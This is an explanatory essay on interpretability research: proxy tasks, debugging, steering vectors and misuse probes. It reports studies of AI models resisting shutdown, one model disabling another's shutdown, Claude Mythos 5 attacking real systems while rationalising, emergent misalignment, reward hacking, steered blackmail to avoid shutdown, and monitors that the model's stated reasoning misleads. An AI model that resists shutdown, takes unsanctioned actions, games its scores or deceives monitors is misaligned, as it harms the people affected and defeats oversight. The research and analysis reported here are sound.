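Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Google DeepMind imagines a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test set full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it no longer measures progress towards the goal.

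This advice is sensible, but it can't remove the main difficulty. Researchers use a proxy because they can't observe the real goal, so they may not notice when the proxy no longer matches the goal. After Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not alerted it to misalignment this severe.

Researchers can see some flaws in advance, though, and correct them. In an earlier hidden-goal exercise, investigators had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind points out that some of the successful solutions amounted to fancy text search. In 2026 Anthropic gave AI agents a version of the task without that data. Agents that could use a natural language autoencoder, which trains a language model to translate activations into ordinary text, found the root cause of the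 model's misalignment more effectively than agents with baseline methods. The new result is better evidence because removing the data removed the easiest way to succeed without looking inside the model.

### Success without insight

It still isn't clear how much anyone understood. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by Yogesh, compares the field to a game with two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve a chosen measure. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Yogesh's main example is natural language autoencoders, because Anthropic concedes that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the tool could describe structure that isn't there.

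In the audit, the researchers could check the answer because another team had deliberately trained the flaw into the model. An invented account of the model's thoughts would probably have misled the agents, so their success is some evidence that the translations contained correct information. It doesn't explain how the translator obtained that information. If nobody had planted the flaw, investigators would need to check the translation another way, perhaps by using it to predict how the model will respond to a changed prompt.

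Yogesh also worries that if work on a model's internals, which is slow and expensive, has to compete with black-box methods on the second scoreboard, projects that teach people something may lose to projects that merely score well. Google DeepMind partly answers this worry by distinguishing between contributing a method and contributing understanding. A new method has to beat its baselines, while a project that offers understanding has to make non-trivial predictions that come true and be about something that matters for safety. The researchers who built the hybrid model, for example, had little need to show that their way of comparing two models was the best available.

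The answer is only partial because the team also thinks that most contributions to safety now come from methods. Today's models differ a lot from the future systems the team is worried about, so most facts about today's models won't be directly useful. The team values its work on the "unknown" direction more as evidence that SAEs can find unexpected things than for what the work showed about made-up answers. A researcher who mainly wants to know why models make things up could reasonably object that the findings about made-up answers matter more.

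### Insight without a use

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answers Google DeepMind's proposal with the story of glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice, whose transformation reminds him of interpretability today. In Orgad and colleagues' summary, he argues that curiosity should drive research because we don't yet know which techniques will lead to insights that people can act on. A commenter on the proposal makes a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

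This is a strong objection to asking for a North Star in advance, but a weaker one to asking for a test. Astronomers could check Newton's mechanics against the positions of the planets more than two centuries before anyone launched a satellite. Google DeepMind says that researchers who only want scientific understanding can do without North Stars but should still validate their findings on objective tasks. It also grants that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much to do. Orgad and colleagues reply to Bau that they want the field to track actionability, not require it of every project.

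The time limit is harder to defend against this objection, because a deep idea could easily take more than two weeks to produce a testable prediction. The team says people can treat the limit as a check-in date, and slower kinds of research need longer. The team mainly wants to prevent researchers from drifting for months without deciding to.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has found tasks helpful for validating a finding at the end of a project, but less so along the way. In a project on the question "What is the Assistant?", the researchers explored for a month or two without a precise aim before they noticed that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to correspond to the model's assistant character. Only then could they test ideas such as whether holding the model at a high value on this direction would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making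 it less capable. According to Google DeepMind, the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had begun by looking for a task.

Lindsey is also cautious because optimising for a result can destroy its value as evidence. His team steered a model against evaluation awareness to measure how often the model would then misbehave. If they had picked whichever steering vector produced the most misbehaviour, they couldn't have trusted the rate they measured.

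Google DeepMind agrees that this approach works for Lindsey's team, but attributes its success partly to unusually good judgement and to being among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is a lot left to find. Most researchers don't have that early access. The two teams' aims have since become more similar. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks and now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does basic science.

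### True, non-trivial and useful

People on both sides sometimes treat an explanation's truth, its non-triviality and its usefulness as a single quality. Each can occur without the other two, as three claims about the chat model illustrate:

| Claim | True | Non-trivial | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Its early layers carry information about the words in the prompt" | Yes | No | No |
| "It uses the subject's gender to choose between 'is' and 'are'" | No | Yes | No |
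| "It guesses when it is tired" | No | No | Yes |

The claim about early layers would hold for almost any network, and the developer can't do anything with it. The claim about gender is specific enough to be wrong, and the model's ordinary outputs refute it. The claim about tiredness is false because the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. If the developer's only sign of tiredness is that the model has started guessing, the claim is also trivial, since nothing could count against it. But if the model does make up more facts in long conversations, a developer who starts a new one to let it "rest" will get better answers.

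Real cases are usually more mixed. The explanation of the circuit that closes quotation marks is true and non-trivial, but few people have a use for it. An explanation can also be non-trivial and useful but false. Suppose the developer finds a direction that seems to track unfamiliar names, and steering with it reduces made-up answers in every test. If all the unfamiliar names in those tests also looked foreign, the direction may track foreign-looking surnames instead. The developer could use it successfully for months before it failed on a question about an obscure tennis player called Susan Miller, whose name is unfamiliar but doesn't look foreign.

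## Understanding for debugging

When the developer's fix fails on Susan Miller, somebody has to debug it. Debugging means finding the cause of an observed fault, then finding a fix that works by correcting that cause. A rule that makes the model answer "I don't know" whenever a prompt contains "Susan Miller" would remove the fault without correcting its cause.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares two ways of debugging ordinary software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a chosen value while the program runs, or use a debugger, which pauses the program and lets the programmer inspect its whole state. Each print statement yields only a few bits of information, and together they may mislead. Programmers who switch to a debugger often suddenly notice that they had been making wrong assumptions. Testing a language model through its prompts and answers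 is like using print statements, and Gao hopes that mechanistic understanding can work like a debugger.

If the comparison is right, looking inside a model should help most when rival explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might with a scheming model. Fixes based on understanding should also last longer. The post's leading commenter objects that a vision for debugging would look quite different from one of full understanding. This seems fair, since programmers use a debugger on the part of a program they suspect and may never read the rest.

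### Gemini and the shutdown script

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* shows how much print statements can reveal. Palisade had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which might mean that they value their own survival. In Google DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to fetch each maths problem, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it received a message that the next call would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed would never submit its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made that next call immediately, so even a quick look at the files counted as resistance.

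The team ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Unclarified instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

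The researchers based the diagnosis on the 16 per cent of runs in which Gemini disobeyed despite the warning. In all of them, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete the main task, or at least save its progress. The researchers also noticed that it sometimes stopped issuing commands because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. They therefore told it which instruction came first and to keep calling for the next task. With the clarified prompts, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run.

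Full compliance after a clear instruction is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks, because a model with a mild preference for survival and a stronger tendency to follow instructions would also comply. The last row is more informative, because a model that valued survival for its own sake would still have had reason to resist after finishing its work. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguity is enough to explain the behaviour, and that the setting is too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival. Gemini may also have treated the situation as a puzzle. In 89 per cent of the runs in which it disobeyed despite the warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

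A commenter on the study proposed another diagnosis. Perhaps the model does work out that staying on would help it finish, but this reasoning isn't enough to override an explicit instruction. The same reasoning could lead it to do other unwanted things that help with its goals, and an instruction about shutdown would prevent only one of them. Another participant replied by distinguishing between a model that resists shutdown because it would stop the current task and a model that training has made inclined to preserve itself in general. The study gives evidence only of the first. The commenter answered that the general danger is the same reasoning applied to more tasks. Both accept that the new prompt fixed the problem in this setting, but they differ on where they would expect the underlying fault to reappear.

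Later results show that the diagnosis doesn't cover every model. In Palisade's follow-up to *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, clearer instructions reduced resistance without ending it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own setting and found them less effective than the ones it had written, which fits the idea that small differences in wording matter a lot. But according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions raised Grok 4's rate of resistance from 93 to 97 per cent, although a clearer instruction ought to reduce confusion.

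Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The researchers were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a different kind of resistance, in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a good history with. In that experiment, the researchers had not stressed the importance of completing a task, so a conflict over priorities doesn't obviously explain Gemini's behavior.

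Whether a model also has a weak preference for survival is the sort of question that Gao thinks requires a debugger.

### Causes in the training data

Sometimes an investigator can find the cause of a failure without studying the model. Casper's post *EIS II* contains a parable based on a real failure from 2015, when users found that a Google image classifier often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher, identifies the neurons and weights involved and supports her hypothesis with five types of evidence. When somebody edits the model accordingly, it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, sees that it includes very few Black people, and suggests retraining on more representative data. This mostly solves the problem without side effects.

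Casper concludes that engineers should judge interpretability against every other tool that might do the job. The parable supports this, but Bob's success still involved understanding. He correctly identified a cause and could use it to predict that the classifier will do badly on other groups missing from the data. Alice has a more detailed explanation that happens to be wrong. Casper made up the outcome, so the story isn't evidence of how often detailed explanations go wrong in practice. A commenter points out that, as of 2018, Google's actual solution was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. This removed the symptom, much like a special rule for Susan Miller.

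Bob's method is less helpful when the fault looks nothing like the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The insecure code alone was therefore not the cause, but this control didn't explain how the original training had affected answers unrelated to code.

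In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the link inside the model. They used an SAE to compare activations before and after the harmful training and found latents that had become more active. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Steering the original model towards this "toxic persona" made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned model away from it reduced the misalignment. On this explanation, the training strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned to imitate and that behaves badly on many subjects besides code.

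The repair needed much less insight. Wang and colleagues found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, and a developer could have tried this without knowing about the latent.

Knowing the cause is more useful when the developer can't change the data, perhaps because nobody can tell which examples are harmful. Google DeepMind gives this version of the problem as an example of a proxy task. Helena Casademunt and colleagues tackled it in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning. They looked for directions in the activations that represented unwanted concepts, and removed those directions while the model trained. If d is such a direction, with length 1, they replaced the activations x with

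x − (x · d)d

so that the model couldn't use the concept to fit the new examples. This reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the narrow task. The result also supports the diagnosis. If the harm spreads through these concepts, blocking them should stop the spread and leave the narrow skill intact. The method still depends on somebody recognising which directions are unwanted.

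### Why Claude attacked real systems

In Anthropic's 2026 security tests, Claude models attacked real targets because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the prompts described a simulation without internet access. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. Anthropic revised this diagnosis in September and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

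Most of the evidence for the revision came from rerunning Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, on edited transcripts. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The investigators then added stronger signs that the systems were real at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live reliably stopped the model from following its planned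 route.

The reruns also suggested that having started on a course of action made the model more likely to continue, which nobody could have learned from the transcript alone. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it.

The investigators also examined the activations with two tools. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control, although the text contained no such hedging. The second, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into text. Its translations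 described the surroundings as real in 44 (19 per cent) of the 234 actions in which the model called them simulated.

Both results may reflect doubts that the model didn't express, but Anthropic regards them as inconclusive. The autoencoder's 19 per cent would be more informative if compared with the rate for a model that really is in a simulation. Translations of some follow-up answers also mentioned "building a justification for continuing". That phrase could be evidence that the model was rationalising, or it could just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

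Investigators made a better comparison with an unreleased research model from another incident. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not act against a real target, but then continued its task. The autoencoder gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of these, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Those answers are the right sort of control, but 10 cases is a small sample.

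Gao's debugger should have been most useful here, because the investigators already knew what the models had done and wanted to know why. But the internal evidence only weakly supported what the reruns had already suggested. Anthropic's investigators still trust the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. But the investigators had gone wrong in July by taking the reasoning at face value. An automated monitor had the same weakness, flagging about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not.

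Researchers studying a separate incident learned much without using the model's internals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

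None of this explains how training produced the behaviour, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as it went on, which is evidence against training having directly rewarded them. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training tasks are scored, contributed to some of the related behaviour. To test whether it could, researchers used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to reward hack. In a simplified simulation of an attack from another company's incident, it attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight production models never did. So reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but it may not have been the cause in Mythos 5.

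Anthropic found a way to reduce biased reasoning in Mythos 5, though it can't fully explain the fault's origin. It trained a second version from the same midpoint with a wider range of alignment tasks, including impossible ones where the model earned its reward by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the second version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

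### Repair by trial and error

Researchers who can measure a fault may be able to fix it without looking for the cause. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and confident answers to questions that a model can't answer. The last is close to the invented chat model's problem. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, sent the result to a separate evaluator and used the score to choose its next attempt.

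The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

and then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. For example, a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on one benchmark has closed half the gap. If it stays at 0.6 on another, its overall score is zero, so an agent gains nothing from a method that works on only one benchmark.

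For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the highest of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. Even so, the results are solid evidence to weigh against Gao's view, because a model that sounded too confident was made more cautious without anyone having to explain why it sounded that way.

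The agents did rely on other people's understanding. Their methods against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests) combined safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", which earlier interpretability research had found in the activations. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from an experiment on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run.

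Trial and error can also miss side effects. For all ten failures, the best methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check for lost abilities missed this because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Somebody who knows how a fix works, and not only that it raises a score, may be able to guess what else it will change instead of having to measure each possible side effect separately.

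The approach becomes much harder when failures are rare. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, a researcher needs about 300,000 runs. Comparing 150 methods would take 45 million runs, and would still show only whether the failure appeared with each method. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability because some failures may appear only during days of work.

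Agents can also improve a score without reducing the problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. Most just reran the same model hoping for a luckier result, and none became a reported method. But a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring. Training can also spoil a test even when nobody cheats. When Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests, the model misbehaved less on that test but did no better on separate audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

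Most importantly, somebody has to know what to measure. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so automated researchers would have had no score to improve. Now that such tests exist, they could start working on the problem. Similarly, a search could probably repair the chat model's answers about Susan Miller once the tests included her name and others like it. To choose the other names, the developer has to know that the old direction tracked foreign-looking surnames.

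## Understanding for controlling behaviour

The developer's steering direction worked for months without anyone knowing what it tracked, until it failed on Susan Miller. People can evidently control a model to some extent without understanding it. Control here means changing what a model does through its internals, as steering does, or watching the internals for signs of unwanted behaviour, as a probe does. How much understanding such control requires is a separate question from how much understanding it proves when it works.

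### Computing a steering direction

The usual recipe starts with pairs of prompts that contrast in one property. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use 50 pairs for each trait, such as formality or politeness. They run the model on both prompts in a pair, record the activations h at one layer, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

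Here N is the number of pairs, and xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the prompts with more and less of the property. Suppose the chat model had only two neurons at this layer, and the developer wrote two pairs:

| Pair | "Admit it if you don't know" | "Always give an answer" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The steering direction is (2, 0). The differences in the second neuron cancel, perhaps because they came from the wording of particular prompts. If the activations on a new question are (1, 3), steering with strength 1 changes them to (3, 3).

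Strength 10 gives (21, 3). The second neuron's value is still 3, but many transformers rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before the next layer reads it. If that length is 1, the second neuron's value becomes 0.95 without steering, 0.71 at strength 1 and only 0.14 at strength 10. If this neuron encodes the topic of the question, later layers receive very little information about the topic at strength 10. Activations this extreme are also unlike those the model produced in training. If the steering direction contains traces of other concepts, increasing the strength amplifies those too.

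In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) give an example of steering a model too strongly. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, away from making things up, and at strength 3 its coherence score fell to 40 per cent. In their five other combinations of model and trait, coherence stayed above 89 per cent.

The average is also a poor guide if the differences point in different directions. If the second difference in the table had been (−2, 3), the average would be (0, 1), which points partly away from the first difference. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering works better when the differences point in similar directions. All seven types of prompt they tried worked on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.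 *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that when the differences point in different directions, the model doesn't represent the behaviour along one direction, so adding one fixed vector can't control it reliably. The developer can check how similar the directions are before steering the model.

### Prompting as the baseline

The developer could also just put "Admit it if you don't know" in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well steering competes with this. They chose 500 concepts and tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. For the concept "Golden Gate Bridge", a good answer mentions the bridge and still does what the user asked. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for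 fluency, and the researchers combined the ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't address the question scores 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes an instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Training learns a small change to the activations | 0.741 |
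| LoRA | Training learns a small change to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training learns one direction that both detects and steers | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The recipe above | 0.239 |
| SAE | The researchers add one latent's direction | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues classify LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits activations. The internal methods therefore did a little better than this classification makes them appear, but the two that interpretability researchers use most did badly.

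Difference in means was nevertheless among the best methods for detecting a concept in text. It scored a passage that contained the concept higher than one that didn't about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a language model asked to rate the passages. Evidently, a method can detect a concept well without steering well. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected each concept raised their detection figure from 70 to 92 per cent but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157.

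Bad labels caused some of the SAEs' poor performance. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, instead of using a language model's descriptions. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score but still scored below prompting, which also improved with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen consider SAE steering a kind of controlled damage, and better suited to research than to products.

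Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what prompting does inside the model that steering doesn't. They took answers that a model had written under a steering prompt, ran the model on the same answers without that prompt, and subtracted the activations. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. So they trained a replacement that sets the strength separately for each token:

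h → h + α × ReLU(h · w + b) × z

The vector z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how much of it to add, based on the activations. Steering this way at every layer beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 compared with 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 compared with 1.075 on the larger one.

Varying the strength accounted for only part of the improvement. A version that also learned to imitate prompting at every layer, but added a constant vector, scored 0.783 and 1.053. On the larger model, though, only the version with varying strength beat prompting. This is a modest but clear case of an observation about the mechanism leading to better control. Prompting mostly stayed ahead on instructions about format, such as writing a set number of sections, and a single direction couldn't reproduce some of these instructions. Models followed instructions more accurately with both methods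 than with prompting alone, although some became less coherent.

A broader comparison from October 2026 is less favourable to steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and also measured side effects, including those on knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals. Heyman and Vandeputte's method still beat prompting on the AxBench score, but every steering method with a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects overall. On the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, while eleven other measures worsened by an average of 12 per cent of their range.

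Some side effects were also larger outside English. On the smaller model, the difference-in-means direction added the concept about as well in four other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance was 0.61 points, compared with 0.27 in English. With prompting, the loss was 0.20, compared with 0.11 in English.

AxBench's ranking therefore no longer holds on the benchmark's own measure, but its practical conclusion still holds for these models, which are small by current standards. Orgad and colleagues ask that an intervention beat prompting without harming other abilities, and none of the steering methods has clearly done so. Steering can still be worth its side effects when a developer wants to adjust the strength of an effect gradually, or when a prompt would defeat the purpose, as when an auditor's prompt could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

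### Steering during training

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the same method to character traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) and called the results persona vectors. From a developer's description of a trait, an automated pipeline writes five instructions that bring it out, five that bring out the opposite, and a set of questions. The model answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes subtracting the vector to suppress a trait and measuring activations along it to monitor the trait.

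A developer can also add the vector during fine-tuning, which is called preventative steering. A simplified example shows why this could prevent the model from learning an unwanted trait. Suppose the training examples are full of flattery, and the model has to move 3 units along the flattery direction to imitate them. Normally, training changes the weights until they supply all 3 units. If the developer adds 3 units to the activations throughout training, the weights don't have to supply any, and the flattery disappears when the developer stops adding them. If the developer adds only 2, the weights learn to supply the remaining unit.

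Casademunt's concept ablation does the reverse, removing a direction so that training can't use it. Neither method steers the finished model, so there is no steering strength to get wrong once people are using it. The strength still matters during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses preventative steering as a baseline, tried strengths of 1 and 5 and found that 5 worked better.

Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering on three open models. Fine-tuning on data that displayed sycophancy or hallucination (making things up) raised the scores for these traits from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. Preventative steering at strength 3 held sycophancy to 28 per cent on Llama, but it reached 60 and 76 per cent on the two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed between 70 and 95 per cent. The models remained coherent, and their scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most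 2.1 points as the steering strength varied.

On those measures alone, the method looks safe but only partly effective. But the hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals. On the smaller Qwen model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent. Tang and colleagues suspect that this welcome side effect largely reverses damage that the hallucination data had done to the model's refusals. With the sycophancy vector on Llama, the success rate on the same test rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, although another safety test improved. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, a developer who knew the hallucination vector only by that name would hardly have expected it to change refusals more than hallucinations.

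### Predicting which features will steer

People used steering for years without a good account of how it works. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) investigated how it works for refusals. An attention head determines which earlier tokens to read from and what information to copy from them. Steering mostly changed what the heads copied. Holding fixed which tokens they read from reduced steering's performance by only about 9 per cent. The direction that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma seemed instead to change which tokens the heads read from. Either the two directions work differently, or the change in attention in Gemma matters less than it seemed.

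Cheng and colleagues also found that they could set 85 to 96 per cent of a steering vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. This makes the intervention smaller, but steering already worked without the explanation.

Knowing the mechanism is more useful when a developer has to choose among features that look alike. In *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), for example, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features active on the word "green". Similar texts activated both features, and both directly promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

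The two features influenced different features later in the model. The one with no effect was connected to features for hex codes, which represent colours as strings of digits. The other was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers reasoned that the first feature should matter if the question asked for a code. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

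They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, with one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which one it was by ranking them. Zero means that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing at random would give 0.5 on average:

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right one |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
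| The same, with the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it, with its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The improvement from the first row to the last moves the right feature from about place 2.8 to place 2.4 in a group of five. The gain is small and based on few examples, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Still, it suggests that SAE features steered so poorly in AxBench partly because their labels mostly described when a feature was active, which may be a poor guide to what it does.

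The same method helped distinguish between several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern discussing it. The researchers strengthened these features in a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown, which it normally refuses to do. Only the feature linked to acting on desperation made the model blackmail when strengthened. An investigator who can predict this knows which feature to monitor.

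### What a working direction proves

The hex-code experiment is good evidence of understanding because the researchers used their explanation to predict a new effect. A direction that simply works is much weaker evidence, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue with a little algebra. For small changes, steering alters the model's output by roughly αJv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If some vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then

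J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers just as well as v. For example, if the two-neuron layer had a third neuron that nothing later reads, (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) would have the same effect. A researcher who had found only the second vector might conclude that the third neuron helps the model admit ignorance.

They also compared the difference in means with the direction in which the activations vary most. The two directions were often nearly perpendicular, and in one case more than 120 degrees apart, yet the resulting texts got similar scores for the trait. This is informative only if both directions had a noticeable effect, since two vectors with no effect would also produce similar scores. The algebra is also exact only for very small changes, and a component that makes no difference on one prompt may matter on another.

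Two directions can therefore have the same effect on every name in a test set but different effects on a name outside it, such as Susan Miller. Successful steering shows that adding a direction changes the output under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show what the direction represents.

### Watching for misuse

Companies already use probes to watch for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every request, because it only has to read activations that Gemini has already computed.

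The probe that the researchers selected was nearly as accurate as a language model. Their error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, since almost all users are harmless. The probe's error was 2.64 per cent, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, was 2.04 per cent. Both missed 8.6 per cent of short attack prompts, so the low figures partly reflect the weighting. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of requests, to Gemini Flash. This gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

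Earlier designs failed badly on inputs unlike their training data. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. On long prompts, one standard design missed 88 per cent of attacks and another missed 99 per cent. The worse one averaged its scores over the whole prompt, which diluted the signal from a short harmful passage. The selected probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of attacks. A simpler design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens missed even fewer but flagged nearly 8 per cent of harmless long prompts.

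To fix this, the researchers had to understand how the probe combined its scores, but they didn't need to know how Gemini represents a cyberattack. They also needed test data that included long prompts, since good results on short ones had not revealed the problem.

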